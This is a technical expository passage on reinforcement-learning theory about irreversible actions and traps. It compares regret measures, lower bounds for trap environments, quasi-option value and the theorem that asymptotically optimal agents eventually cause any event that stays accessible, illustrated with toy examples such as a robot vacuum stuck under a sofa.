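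This result assumes that the agent can return to its starting state from every state it can reach. It can then travel between any two reachable states, so none of its available actions is irreversible. The model may contain traps, but the agent cannot reach them, so the result does not show that an agent can learn safely when traps are reachable. Fruit and colleagues consider the assumption fairly common in practice, since any task that regularly resets to the start satisfies it.

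The robot vacuum cleaner satisfies the assumption if it starts in the hall and can always get out from under the sofa. The assumption fails if the robot can get stuck there. It also fails if the robot starts in its box, even though leaving the box does no harm. Fruit and colleagues list this kind of start as an open problem.

TUCRL still loses some reward because the agent doesn't know which states exist. Fruit and colleagues illustrate this with two states, $x$ and $y$. In $x$, the agent can take a safe action that gives a reward of 1/2 per step, or try to move to $y$, which succeeds with an unknown probability $\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is positive, the best policy eventually averages a reward of 1 per step. If $\varepsilon$ is zero, the attempts are wasted and the best average is 1/2.

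No finite number of failures proves that $\varepsilon$ is zero. An algorithm that learns reasonably fast for every positive $\varepsilon$ must therefore keep trying even when $\varepsilon$ is zero, and its regret cannot stay as low as a power of $\log T$. The diameter is $1/\varepsilon$ for positive $\varepsilon$ and infinite at zero. But the agent loses only half a unit of reward on a failed attempt and stays where it was.

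### Bias span and hitting cost

A better measure would depend on how much a bad position costs, and not only on how far apart the states are. The bias span, which compares the total reward from the best and worst starting states in the long run, does this. Dai and Walter (2019), in *Maximum Expected Hitting Cost of a Markov Decision Process*, propose another measure that lies between the bias span and the diameter. They count the reward that the agent misses on a trip, compared with earning the maximum at every step:

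$$\kappa = \max_{s,s'} \; \min_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{h-1} (r_{\max} - r_t)\right],$$

where $h$ is the number of steps that policy $\pi$ takes to get from $s$ to $s'$. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, each step of the trip costs at most 1, so $\kappa$ cannot exceed the diameter. Dai and Walter show that $\kappa$ can replace $D$ in the regret bound for UCRL2, as long as it is at least 1, and the algorithm doesn't need to know its value.

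A one-way distance is closer to the everyday idea of recovery. Tarbouriech, Garcelon and colleagues (2020), in *No-Regret Exploration in Goal-Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, study tasks with a goal state. They measure the expected number of steps that the fastest policy needs to reach the goal from the worst starting point. In the flat, the natural goal is the living room, where the robot earns its reward. The measures give different results for four versions of the flat:

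| Version of the flat | Diameter | Maximum expected hitting cost | Bias span | Longest trip to the living room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, with a one in ten chance of escape | 11 | 11 | 5.5 | 11 |
| Same, but each wriggle earns 0.4 | 11 | 7 | 1.5 | 11 |
| Original, with the box as a fourth state | Infinite | Infinite | 5.5 | 11 |
| No way out from under the sofa | Infinite | Infinite | 0.5 | Infinite |

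In the second version, the robot collects some dust while it struggles. It then loses 0.6 in reward on each of ten wriggles and 1 on the drive back, so the hitting cost is 7. The diameter stays at 11.

With the box included, the hitting cost is infinite because the robot misses at least 0.5 in reward on each step that it fails to return to the box. Dai and Walter point out that the hitting cost can be finite when the diameter is infinite only if the best policy earns the maximum reward on average, in which case the robot would lose no reward by failing to reach the box.

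The last row shows a limitation of the bias span, which falls from 5.5 to 0.5 when the sofa loses its exit, even though the robot's prospects become much worse. The span falls because bias compares the reward from a state with the best long-run average available from that same state. A robot stuck forever can only average zero and earns exactly zero, so its bias is zero.

Dai and Walter assume that the best achievable average reward is the same from every state. Otherwise, they note, a learner that doesn't know the environment may move to a worse region and incur linear regret. Boone and Zhang's bias-span regret bound likewise covers only weakly communicating MDPs. Regret bounds based on the bias span already assume that an environment has no traps, so a small bias span isn't evidence that it has none.

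Of the four measures, only the one-way distance distinguishes the harmless box from the sofa with no exit. It becomes infinite exactly when the robot can reach a place from which it cannot get back to work. Tarbouriech and colleagues can handle such dead ends only by letting the agent return to the start at any time for a fixed penalty $J$. The dead ends are then no longer permanent, and $J$ replaces the infinite distance in their regret bound.

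An agent also can't rely on measuring the bias span before it explores. *Finding good policies in average-reward Markov Decision Processes without prior knowledge* (2024) proves that no number of samples fixed in advance is always enough for a tight estimate. The proof compares two nearly identical environments, whose best average rewards are 1/2 and slightly more than 1/2. The bias span is 1/2 in one and can be made arbitrarily large in the other.

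An algorithm can achieve low regret without such an estimate, and recent work has greatly reduced the number of steps needed. According to Zamir and colleagues, the guarantee for PMEVI-DT reaches the optimal rate only when $T$ is at least $H^{10}S^{40}A^{20}$, where $H$ is the bias span, $S$ the number of states and $A$ the number of actions. If all three are 10, that is $10^{70}$ steps. Their algorithm needs $H^2S^3A$, or a million steps in this case, ignoring constants and logarithms. They also prove that no algorithm can improve on the factor of $H^2$ in the corresponding term of the regret bound without knowing $H$ in advance.

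None of these numbers shows which actions are irreversible. To identify them, an agent needs to know how the environment's states are connected. Yu and Heidt use Bather's decomposition, which sorts the states into groups within which the agent can move freely, plus transient states that it eventually leaves for good. They describe it as a way to find regions that are safe to explore with existing methods. Their algorithm must know in advance which states each action can lead to, but not how likely each result is.

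### Mistakes that take a long time to repair

If every action is reversible, the remaining worry is how long recovery takes. An injury that takes ten years to heal is reversible, but few people would call it minor. The argument from regret to serious errors is strongest when recovery is slow, because an agent may have to risk a long setback to find out what works best.

Zamir and colleagues prove a result that provides half of this argument. Their environment has two states. In the starting state, the agent can stay and receive a reward of 1/2 per step, or try to leave, which gives no reward and succeeds with probability $1/B$. In one version of the environment, the agent can remain in the second state and receive a reward of 1 at every step, but in the other version it must return to the start after receiving that reward once.

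The agent can tell the two versions apart only by reaching that state, which takes $B$ attempts on average. If its expected regret is below $T/4$ in the better version, where it can remain in the state, its expected regret in the other version is at least a constant times $B$. An agent that knew beforehand that the bias span was at most 1/2 could rule out the better version and skip the search.

So an agent without such knowledge has to search to achieve low regret, but here it loses only time, in a harmless place. An invented example replaces the waiting with a pit. An agent stands in a control room with ten identical levers and earns 1/2 per step as long as it touches none of them. One lever opens a room where the agent earns 1 per step and can walk back at any time. Each of the other nine drops the agent into a pit, where it earns nothing for $D$ steps on average before it climbs back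 to the control room. Every state is reachable from every other, and the diameter is about $D$.

An agent that tries the levers in random order falls 4.5 times on average before it finds the right one, since it is equally likely to fall anywhere from zero to nine times. Each fall adds about $D$ to its regret relative to an optimal policy, which pulls the right lever at once. With $T = 10{,}000$ and $D = 100$, the search adds about 450 on average, compared with 5,000 for staying put. Continuing makes sense even after a run of bad luck. After five falls, about 9,500 steps and five levers remain. The agent can expect two more falls, which would add 200, whereas giving up would add 4,750.

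A cleverer algorithm cannot avoid this risk. Until the agent pulls a lever, it sees the same thing wherever the good lever is, so the probability that it ever pulls one doesn't depend on the good lever's location. If it never pulls one, its regret is 5,000. To keep its expected regret below 500, it must therefore pull a lever with probability above 90%. Whichever lever it pulls first is wrong in nine out of ten arrangements. Averaged over all arrangements, the agent falls into the pit at least once with probability above 81%.

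Low regret can therefore require errors that are slow to repair, at least in some environments. This conclusion comes from the ten-lever example, not from the theorem of Jaksch and colleagues. The control room has only three states, so it doesn't meet the theorem's conditions.

Searching adds about $4.5D$ to the regret and staying put adds $T/2$, so searching is worthwhile only when the recovery time $D$ is below about $T/9$, where $T$ is the horizon. For a run of 10,000 steps, the limit is about 1,100. If each step is a day, the run lasts 27 years. If the pit takes 1,000 days to climb out of, searching adds about 4,500 to the regret, compared with 5,000 for staying put. An agent that minimises regret would therefore accept an average of twelve years in the pit to get full reward for the remaining years.

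The limit also depends on how good the known option is. If staying put gave a reward of 0.9 per step, it would forgo only 1,000 in reward over the whole run, and searching would stop being worthwhile at a recovery time of about 220 steps.

These comparisons assume that the agent is given the pit's depth. UCRL2 is not, and it treats each untried lever as a possible way to the best room, so it would start pulling levers however deep the pit is. Over 10,000 steps, a pit that takes a million steps to escape is nearly as bad as one with no exit, although the diameter is infinite only when there is no exit.

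If the pit has an exit, a long enough horizon makes searching for the good lever worthwhile. When recovery takes a million steps, searching is a bad choice over 10,000 steps and a good one over 10 million. To achieve sublinear regret wherever the good lever is, the agent must eventually try the levers, however long escape takes, as long as escape is possible.

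## What happens when an unknown action may be permanent?

If the agent can't leave a bad state, more time no longer makes exploration worthwhile. Kosoy shows this with two very small environments. In the first, the agent earns 1 per step as long as it takes action $a$. If it ever takes action $b$, it moves to a state where it earns 0 forever, whatever it does. The second environment swaps the two actions, so $b$ earns the reward and $a$ leads to the trap. The agent doesn't know which environment it is in.

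The agent has to choose its first action before it has seen anything that could tell the environments apart. The probability $p$ that it starts with $a$ is therefore the same in both. Where $a$ is the good action, the agent falls into the trap with probability $1-p$ and loses the reward of the whole run, so its expected regret is at least $(1-p)T$. Where $b$ is the good action, its expected regret is at least $pT$. These add up to

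$$(1-p)T + pT = T,$$

so at least one of them is $T/2$ or more. The agent can do no better than toss a coin, which gives an expected regret of $T/2$ in both environments and a 50% chance of permanent loss. With ten actions, of which only one is safe, the chance of permanent loss rises to 90%.

This argument doesn't use the diameter, which is infinite in both environments. Over 4,000 steps, it guarantees a regret of at least 2,000, whereas the theorem of Jaksch and colleagues guarantees at least 60 in the ten-state example. Its bound grows in proportion to $T$, while theirs grows in proportion to $\sqrt{T}$. The agent in the ten-state example loses reward because it doesn't have enough time to find out which action is better. In Kosoy's pair, the agent finds out after one step, but if it chose wrongly, it can no longer use what it learned.

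The idea is older than Kosoy's paper. Hutter (2000), in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, described a pair of environments in which the agent's first output sends it to "heaven", where it gets a reward of 1 at every later step, or to "hell", where it gets 0. Plaut and colleagues call their version the "Heaven or Hell" problem, in which one action leads to high reward forever, the other leads to low reward forever, and the agent cannot tell which is which.

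Most regret theory avoids this problem by assumption. According to Kosoy, researchers either assume that there are no traps or divide time into episodes. In some episodic models, the agent returns to the start after each episode. In others, it stays where it is, but its regret in each episode is measured only against the best policy from its current position. An agent in a trap then has no further regret, because no policy could do better from there. Hutter suggested a similarly lenient standard, which counts choosing hell as one wrong decision rather than a loss of $T$ units of reward. He considered this fairer because the agent had too little information to choose correctly. This is a reasonable way to judge the agent's skill, but the agent remains in the trap and keeps losing reward.

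### Adding a safe default

Plaut and colleagues also explain that an agent can't neglect an unexplored action, because it could lead to paradise, but can't risk trying it either, because it could lead to disaster. This choice differs slightly from the one in the Heaven or Hell problem, where both actions are unknown, so the agent has no known action to take instead.

Suppose the agent has a safe default, an action it knows beforehand will not lead into a trap, which gives a reward of 1/2 per step. It can also try one unknown action, which permanently fixes its reward at either 1 or 0 per step. The agent tries the unknown action at the start with probability $q$ and otherwise stays with the default for the whole run.

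Let $q$ be the probability that the agent tries the unknown action. If the action is good, the best policy collects $T$. The agent misses half of that when it stays with the default, so its expected regret is $(1-q)T/2$. If the action is a trap, the best policy stays with the default and collects $T/2$. The agent loses all of that when it tries the action, so its expected regret is $qT/2$. The two regrets add up to $T/2$, so the larger one is at least $T/4$.

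The agent could also use the default for a while and try the unknown action later. If it tries after $n$ steps, it has missed $n/2$ in the good case, and it loses $(T-n)/2$ in the bad case. The sum is again $T/2$. The default reveals nothing about the unknown action, so the agent can't choose the moment according to which case it is in. The bound of $T/4$ therefore holds for every strategy. For a run of 1,000 steps, four strategies compare as follows:

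| Strategy | Expected regret if the action is good | Expected regret if it is a trap | Chance of permanent loss if it is a trap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never try | 500 | 0 | 0% |
| Toss a coin at the start | 250 | 250 | 50% |
| Use the default for 500 steps, then try | 250 | 250 | 100% |
| Try at once | 0 | 500 | 100% |

An agent can rule out permanent loss only if it has a safe default. It can then do so by never trying the unknown action, but this means it can't guarantee low regret. The agent in the top row of the table never comes to harm in the trap, but it ties with the agent that tries the action at once for the highest worst-case regret. An agent designed to minimise worst-case regret would either toss the coin or try the action halfway through. Regret alone gives no reason to prefer either, although an agent that tries halfway through is certain to end up in the trap if there is one.

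No agent can keep its expected regret low in both cases. If an agent's expected regret is below 1% of $T$ in the good case, it is above 49% of $T$ in the bad case. A fall into the trap adds at most $T/2$ to its regret, so in the bad case the agent must fall in with a probability above 98%.

The max-min rule, another rule for decisions under total uncertainty, gives a different answer. It compares the worst possible reward from each option, without subtracting what a better-informed agent would have earned. The worst reward from trying is 0 and the worst from the default is $T/2$, so the agent never tries. *A Non-Bayesian Approach to Decision-Making with Irreversibilities* applies the max-min rule to irreversible economic choices. The rule is safe here, but an agent following it would also refuse an action that is almost certainly good.

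Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, prove a related result for a setting where a single mistake can lose about as much reward as the agent could gain in the whole run. In each round, the agent sees an input and either abstains, which always gives 0, or commits, which means following a policy it learned earlier. Committing gives at most 1 but can cause an arbitrarily large loss. The agent knows that committing works on one familiar input, and that the reward changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance between inputs.

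Suppose that every input the agent meets lies at distance $T$ from the familiar one. Committing might give 1 every time or $1-LT$, and the agent can't tell which until it commits. Liaw and Plaut average over these two possibilities. If the agent ever commits, it loses at least $LT-1$ in the bad case, or $(LT-1)/2$ on average. If it never commits, it misses $T$ in the good case, or $T/2$ on average. Its average regret is therefore at least linear in $T$ whether or not it ever commits.

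Liaw and Plaut conclude that the best strategy is to abstain every time. Their calculation doesn't support this for every value of $L$, because an agent that has made one harmful mistake can go back to abstaining. With $L = 0.5$, $T = 1{,}000$ and no noise in the rewards, a single trial gives a regret of 499 in the bad case, whereas always abstaining gives a regret of 1,000 in the good case. An agent that cares only about regret would try once. Abstaining makes sense if a loss of 499 in one round is a catastrophe that later rewards cannot make up for, but the regret formula doesn't include that judgement about harm.

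### How likely does the trap have to be?

Suppose the agent now assigns probability $w$ to the unknown action being a trap. Trying the action gives an expected reward of $(1-w)T$, and the default gives $T/2$. These are equal at $w = 1/2$, so the agent should try the action if $w < 1/2$.

This threshold is high because the trap merely pays nothing. More generally, let the default pay $d$ per step and let the trap cost $c$ per step. Trying is worthwhile only if $(1-w) - wc > d$, or

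$$w < \frac{1-d}{1+c}.$$

If the default gives a reward of 0.9 per step and the trap gives 0, the agent should accept a risk of up to 10%. If the trap gives −99 per step, the limit drops to 0.1%. The horizon doesn't appear in this formula because a permanent loss grows with the length of the run, just as the gain does. In the ten-lever example, a long enough run made the search worthwhile because each fall used up only a limited amount of time.

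*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) deliberately uses the effect of a large $c$. The true rewards in its model lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior (its initial probabilities for different environments) allows for large negative rewards. Once the agent expects high rewards, an unfamiliar plan can improve them only slightly but might lead to a huge loss, so the agent avoids it. A trusted mentor does the exploring instead.

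An agent that maximises expected reward under its prior is called Bayes-optimal. *Computational complexity of RL with traps* points out that Bayes-optimality remains well defined when there are traps, whereas requiring low regret is problematic. But a Bayes-optimal agent isn't necessarily safe. If it considers both of Kosoy's environments equally likely, either first action is Bayes-optimal, and each has a 50% chance of leading into the trap.

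The answer also depends heavily on the prior. Leike and Hutter (2015) show this in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* for AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximises expected reward under a prior over every environment a computer could simulate. For any computable policy, they construct a "dogmatic prior" that puts most of its weight on an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows the policy, but gives zero reward forever after the first departure. The agent then follows the policy for as long as it expects more than some small reward $\varepsilon$ from doing so.

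The agent's experience never corrects this belief, because the environments with and without the hell produce the same observations with the same probabilities as long as the agent follows the policy. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the agent keeps believing with about 99% probability that any departure leads to hell, so it would stick with a policy that earns 0.02 per step even if another action would earn 1.

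A dogmatic prior built around a safe policy protects the agent from real traps as well as imaginary ones, but one built around a reckless policy would hold the agent to that policy just as firmly for as long as the policy looked promising. Ebtekar and Cohen say more generally that AIXI's prior determines whether it avoids traps or heads into them. Assigning a probability to the trap therefore lets the agent make a decision, but the decision is only as good as the knowledge behind that probability.

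### When waiting brings information

Economists in the 1970s studied a similar choice about projects that permanently destroy natural areas. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that uncertainty about environmental costs can be a reason to restrict a project. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring motorway around Paris that would cut through public forests. Both papers support waiting when more information is coming, even if the decision-maker is not averse to risk.

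Fisher and Hanemann (1985) explain the argument in *Quasi-Option Value* with a two-period model. The following numbers are invented. A reservoir would permanently flood a valley and bring a benefit of 10 in the first period. In the second period, the reservoir will turn out to be worth 100 or −60, with equal probability, depending on whether the valley contained anything valuable. Building now is worth $10 + 50 - 30 = 30$ on average.

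A planner who expects to learn nothing values building later at $50 - 30 = 20$, and so builds now. But if the planner will know the answer by the second period, waiting is worth 50, because the planner then builds only in the good case and avoids the loss of 60 in the bad one. Ignoring the future information understates the value of waiting by 30, a difference economists call the quasi-option value. If the reservoir brought 40 in the first period, however, building now would be worth 60, and waiting would be a mistake. Arrow and Fisher claimed only that irreversibility lowers an action's net benefit, not that irreversible actions are always wrong.

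The same reasoning applies to the agent with the safe default. Suppose it runs for 1,000 steps and thinks the unknown action has a 20% chance of being a trap. If it tries the action at once, it expects a reward of 800. Suppose also that after 100 steps, researchers elsewhere will find out what the action does. If the agent waits for their answer, it collects 50 first. For the remaining 900 steps, it earns 1 per step with probability 80% and 1/2 per step otherwise, which adds 810 on average. Waiting therefore gives an expected reward of 860, and it is better than trying at once as long as the answer arrives in fewer than 250 steps.

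The lower bound of $T/4$ also does not apply to the agent that waits. That agent never enters the trap, and its regret is at most 50, the reward it misses while waiting if the action turns out to be good. The $T/4$ bound holds only if the agent can learn about the unknown action only by taking it. In that case, the agent learns nothing by waiting and loses an average of 0.3 in reward for each step it delays. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, similarly notes that delay brings no gain if there is no way to learn what is unknown.

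Fisher and Hanemann call learning dependent when only the project itself reveals its consequences, and independent when the information comes from elsewhere. They agree with earlier critics that dependent learning strengthens the case for at least some development. Their example is oil off the coast of California, where a company may have to drill to find out whether there is enough to sell. But exploratory wells are much smaller than a full oil field. Fisher and Hanemann also argue that uncertainty about environmental damage usually calls for research instead, such as having biologists study the medicinal properties of plants before anyone clears the land. The agent in the safe-default problem can't try the action on a small scale or study it from a distance.

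### Are real environments adversarial?

One objection is that worst-case arguments are too pessimistic, because nobody designs the real world to defeat a particular algorithm.

Kosoy's argument holds even if no opponent chooses the environment. If a coin toss decides which of the two environments the agent is in, every agent has a 50% chance of falling into the trap and an expected regret of at least $T/2$. The argument requires only that the agent lacks the information to choose the right action. The objection is much stronger when the agent has some information. If $a$ is the good action in 99% of cases, an agent that starts with $a$ has a 1% chance of permanent loss and an expected regret of $T/100$, which is still linear in $T$ but 50 times smaller.

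A 1% risk of permanent loss may be acceptable once, but an agent that takes it 100 times independently has a 63% chance of at least one such loss. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) therefore sets a stricter goal than low average regret. The agent's chance of catastrophe over the whole run should approach that of a mentor as the run gets longer. Low average regret would allow a risk of $1/\sqrt{T}$ in each of $T$ rounds, because the average risk goes to zero as $T$ grows. But in a run of 10,000 rounds, that risk is 1% per round, and the agent is practically certain to cause a catastrophe at some point.

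In some tasks, however, the problem doesn't arise. Hutter distinguishes environments that the agent's output doesn't influence, such as when it predicts the next symbol in a sequence. A program that forecasts the weather can be wrong today without affecting tomorrow's weather, so it loses only one point for each error. The trap argument applies to agents whose actions change what they can do later.

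### When doing nothing is also irreversible

Another objection is that there may be no safe default, because doing nothing can also cause permanent damage. A doctor who waits for a clearer diagnosis may lose the chance to treat the patient, and a self-driving car is not safe if it stops in the fast lane of a motorway.

The OECD chapter discusses this problem for climate policy. Governments that spend money on cutting emissions can't get it back if warming turns out to be harmless, which is a reason to wait for better science. But emissions continue while they wait, and the resulting warming may also be irreversible, so precaution can be a reason to act early. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) cite the Rio Declaration, in which governments agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage.

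Even a small risk from waiting can outweigh the value of information. Suppose the agent will still learn after 100 steps whether the unknown action is a trap, but each step on the default now has a 0.1% chance of ending in a trap too. The value of waiting falls from 860 to about 750, less than the 800 that the agent expects from trying the unknown action at once. Waiting also doesn't lower the total chance of permanent loss, which is about 20% either way. An agent that waits has a 9.5% chance of permanent loss before it learns about the unknown action, and if that action turns out to be a trap, it has to spend the remaining 900 steps on the risky default.

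## Does an agent that never stops exploring end in disaster?

An agent with a safe default can avoid a trap by never trying the unknown action, but then it never learns whether the action is good. An agent that must eventually act as well as possible in any environment has to find out. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, proved that, under a mild assumption, such an agent eventually causes every event that it keeps having a real chance of causing, including its own destruction if that is one of them.

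### Doing well in the long run

The result applies to a much broader class of environments than MDPs. The next observation and reward may depend on everything that has happened so far, as long as a computer program could calculate their probabilities. For example, an environment might give a reward of 1 whenever the agent correctly labels the current step number as prime or composite. The agent never returns to an earlier situation, because the step number keeps rising.

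Performance in these environments is usually measured with discounting, which gives later rewards less weight. The value of a policy $\pi$ after a history $h_{<t}$ is the weighted average of the rewards the agent can expect from step $t$ onwards:

$$V^\pi(h_{<t}) = \frac{1}{\Gamma_t}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma_k r_k \,\Big|\, h_{<t}\right].$$

Here $\gamma_k$ is the weight of step $k$, and $\Gamma_t$ is the sum of all weights from step $t$ on. A value of 1 means maximal reward forever. If each step has 10% less weight than the one before, all the steps 22 or more ahead together make up less than a tenth of the total weight.

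Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, defined two versions of asymptotic optimality. Let $V^*$ be the best value that any policy could achieve from the agent's current position. A strongly asymptotically optimal agent closes the gap to $V^*$ in every computable environment with probability 1:

$$V^*(h_{<t}) - V^\pi(h_{<t}) \to 0 .$$

A weakly asymptotically optimal agent only needs the average of this gap over all steps so far to go to zero. It can make infinitely many bad mistakes, provided that they take up a vanishing share of its time. Both versions compare the agent with the best it can still do, so an agent that has walked into an inescapable "hell" counts as optimal, as Lattimore and Hutter acknowledge.

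They also proved that no deterministic agent can meet the strong version, at least when its discount weights are computable. Suppose pressing "up" pays 1/2 and pressing "down" pays 0, but a long enough run of "down" might unlock a reward of 1 forever. An agent that never tries a long run could miss this reward, but a deterministic agent that keeps trying them has a value well below 1/2 at the start of each one.

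An agent that explores at random can avoid this dilemma by exploring so rarely that it barely reduces its expected reward. For example, an agent that explores with probability $1/t$ at step $t$ explores about 14 times on average in the first million steps. It never stops for good, because the sum $1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + \dots$ grows without limit.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, used randomness in this way to build the first agent that provably meets the strong version. Their agent, Inq, considers "expeditions" of every length, each planned to reveal as much as possible about its environment. The more Inq expects to learn from an expedition, the more likely it is to take the next step. It decides again at every step whether to continue, so it rarely completes long expeditions. Inq has only a finite amount to learn, so its probability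 of exploring approaches zero.

### Why the agent has to try everything

The theorem relies on what Cohen and colleagues call the No Heaven assumption, that the agent's value in the true environment does not approach 1. This rules out near-maximal reward forever, but the agent may still receive the maximum reward infinitely often. The flat with the robot vacuum cleaner satisfies the assumption because no policy there averages a reward above 0.5.

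Under this assumption, they prove the Try Everything lemma, which covers any situation that a program could recognise and any plan with a fixed number of steps that a program could carry out. If the situation recurs infinitely often, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent carries out the plan in that situation infinitely often, with probability 1.

To see why, suppose the robot can also bump into the living-room wall, which earns nothing and has no other effect. Suppose it does this 1,000 times and then never again, although it keeps returning to the living room. Now imagine a second flat that is identical except that the robot earns a reward of 1 at every step from the 1,001st bump on.

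The robot never makes that bump, so its observations and behaviour are the same in both flats. Whenever it is in the second living room, one more bump would give it a value of 1, but its value is at most 0.5. This gap of at least 0.5 recurs forever, so the robot is not asymptotically optimal in the second flat. That flat is computable, so the robot doesn't meet the standard. The same argument works for any number of bumps, so a robot that does meet the standard can never stop bumping into the wall.

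The proof needs the No Heaven assumption because a robot that already had a value close to 1 would lose almost nothing by ignoring the second flat. For longer plans, Cohen and colleagues use induction. An agent that carries out the first $m-1$ steps of a plan infinitely often can't always avoid taking the last one.

A weakly asymptotically optimal agent needs to try everything only in situations that take up a positive share of its time. If the robot entered the living room only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, it could ignore the wall, because mistakes at those steps would not affect its long-run average.

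The lemma applies to harmful plans as well as pointless ones. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues had already warned in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016) that asymptotic optimality forces an agent to investigate every trap, in case one holds something valuable. Leike and Hutter similarly criticized BayesExp, an agent that explores whenever it expects to learn more than a slowly falling threshold. To meet even the weak standard, BayesExp must take actions it knows are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

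Nothing in the robot's experience suggests that the next bump will be different. It has to allow for that possibility only because, to meet the standard, it must succeed in every computable environment. If its designers could rule out the second flat beforehand, the robot would not have to keep testing the wall.

A co-author of the 2020 paper recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, which meant giving up on asymptotic optimality, but it bothered him that he might be missing a great deal.

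### Destroyed or incapacitated

An event is accessible infinitely often if three conditions hold together:

- Some recognisable situation recurs infinitely often.
- In that situation, the agent could carry out a certain plan of $k$ steps.
- Each time it did so, the event would happen with at least some fixed probability $\varepsilon > 0$.

If no situation and plan meet these conditions, the event becomes inaccessible. The theorem now follows in a few lines. If the event stays accessible, the lemma implies that the agent carries out the plan infinitely often. The chance that the event has still not happened after $n$ separate attempts is at most

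$$(1-\varepsilon)^n ,$$

which goes to zero as $n$ grows. If each attempt has a 1% chance of causing the event, the chance of avoiding it is about 0.004% after 1,000 attempts. With probability 1, every event therefore either happens or becomes inaccessible. For weakly asymptotically optimal agents, every event either happens or stops being accessible in a positive share of steps.

Suppose the robot has no way out from under the sofa. Until it gets stuck, it is always in the hall or the living room, where it can sweep under the sofa within two steps, and each sweep there traps it with probability 1/2. Getting stuck therefore stays accessible, so a strongly asymptotically optimal robot gets stuck with probability 1, even though it could earn 0.5 per step by sweeping the open floor. In the two-environment argument, by contrast, the agent had no known safe action, and its probability of permanent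 loss was only 1/2.

Cohen and colleagues apply the theorem to the event "the agent gets destroyed". They don't define destruction exactly, since the proof works for any event definable from the agent's history. For example, it could mean that all future rewards are zero, or that the agent's actions no longer affect what it observes. If destruction becomes inaccessible, they call the agent incapacitated. They argue that an advanced agent in the real world can normally destroy itself, so losing this ability implies a huge loss of capacity. They accept that "incapacitated" doesn't suit a chess program, which never had the ability.

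The word also suggests more damage than the theorem proves. If the owner puts a gate at the top of the stairs, the robot can no longer fall down them, but it still works. A robot stuck under the sofa can't fall down the stairs either. The event has become inaccessible in both cases, and the theorem does not distinguish between them. Disaster follows only if the agent remains able to destroy itself for as long as it works normally. This is plausible for a machine in the open world, but it depends on the environment, and the theorem doesn't establish it.

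The theorem also covers events other than the agent's destruction, including welcome ones. If the robot's camera would record a broken vase, the robot eventually breaks the vase or loses the opportunity to do so. Its owner can remove the opportunity by putting the vase on a high shelf.

### A lenient standard with no timetable

Researchers already knew that agents designed for low regret in communicating environments fall into traps if there are any. Cohen and colleagues show that asymptotic optimality also leads to destruction or incapacity. They consider this result more substantial because asymptotic optimality is a much weaker requirement. An agent with sublinear regret must eventually do as well as was possible from the beginning, whereas an asymptotically optimal agent only has to do as well as it still can.

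The leniency also means the theorem applies to agents that can exist. No agent can have sublinear regret in every computable environment, because no agent can have it in both of Kosoy's two environments. But in both of them, every agent is optimal from its second step on, since nothing it does after the first step matters.

Leike and colleagues show that asymptotic optimality implies sublinear regret if the agent can recover from its mistakes and its discounting is well behaved. But sublinear regret does not imply strong asymptotic optimality. For example, suppose one arm of a bandit always pays 1, the other always pays 0, and an agent pulls the bad arm only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. Its regret after a million steps is only 20, but its value falls clearly short of the optimum each time it is about to pull the bad arm.

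Discounting separates the two standards further. An agent that discounts by 10% per step values seven steps of maximal reward followed by nothing at 0.52, and a reward of 1/2 per step forever at 0.5. It would therefore choose the trap even if it knew exactly what would happen. Leike and colleagues note that this is why even the optimal discounted policy can have linear regret when mistakes are permanent.

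The theorem implies no minimum probability of disaster for any deployment of fixed length, because asymptotic optimality constrains an agent's behavior only in the limit. With the usual geometric discounting, an agent could follow a safe default for the first million steps, then start running Inq as if the environment were new, and still meet the strong standard.

Even after exploration begins, disaster may take a long time. Suppose the robot avoids the sofa for a million steps and then sweeps under it with probability $1/t$ at step $t$. Its chance of being stuck is about 29% by step two million and 90% by step 100 million. Leike and colleagues think a concrete rate of convergence is probably impossible for such large classes of environments, which would also make it difficult to predict in general when disaster will happen.

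Many agents also fall outside the theorem because they do not meet its standard of optimality. Lattimore and Hutter proved that no computable deterministic agent is even weakly asymptotically optimal. Their proof uses an environment that calculates the agent's next action and gives a reward of 1 for any other action. The result covers any program that gets its apparent randomness from a fixed formula. Such a program may still explore recklessly, but the theorem doesn't prove that it must.

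Cohen and colleagues write in their introduction that the results apply to any agent that "cannot exclude a priori any computable environment". This claim is too broad because, as their own discussion of AIXI shows, AIXI gives every computable environment some probability but may still stop exploring.

### When a Bayes-optimal agent stops exploring

A Bayes-optimal agent explores only if it expects the information to be worth the cost. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with two actions. The familiar action always pays 1/2. The other action pays 0 until some unknown step $i$ and 1 from then on, or it may never pay at all. The agent believes that it never pays with probability 1/2, and that it starts paying at step $i$ with probability

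$$\frac{1}{2(i+1)(i+2)} .$$

The probability that it pays from the very beginning, at step 0, is therefore 1/4. The agent discounts by 10% per step. If it tries the uncertain action at step 0 and succeeds, it can collect 1 forever. If it fails and returns to the familiar action, it has lost only one reward. The trial is worth

$$0.25 \times 1 + 0.75 \times 0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.5875,$$

compared with 0.5 for never trying, so a Bayes-optimal agent explores early on.

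Now suppose the agent tries the uncertain action at step 100 and gets nothing. This rules out every starting time up to 100, and the probability that the action will ever pay drops to 1/103. Even if every remaining possibility paid off at once, another trial would be worth at most

$$\frac{102}{103} \times 0.45 + \frac{1}{103} \times 1 \approx 0.455 .$$

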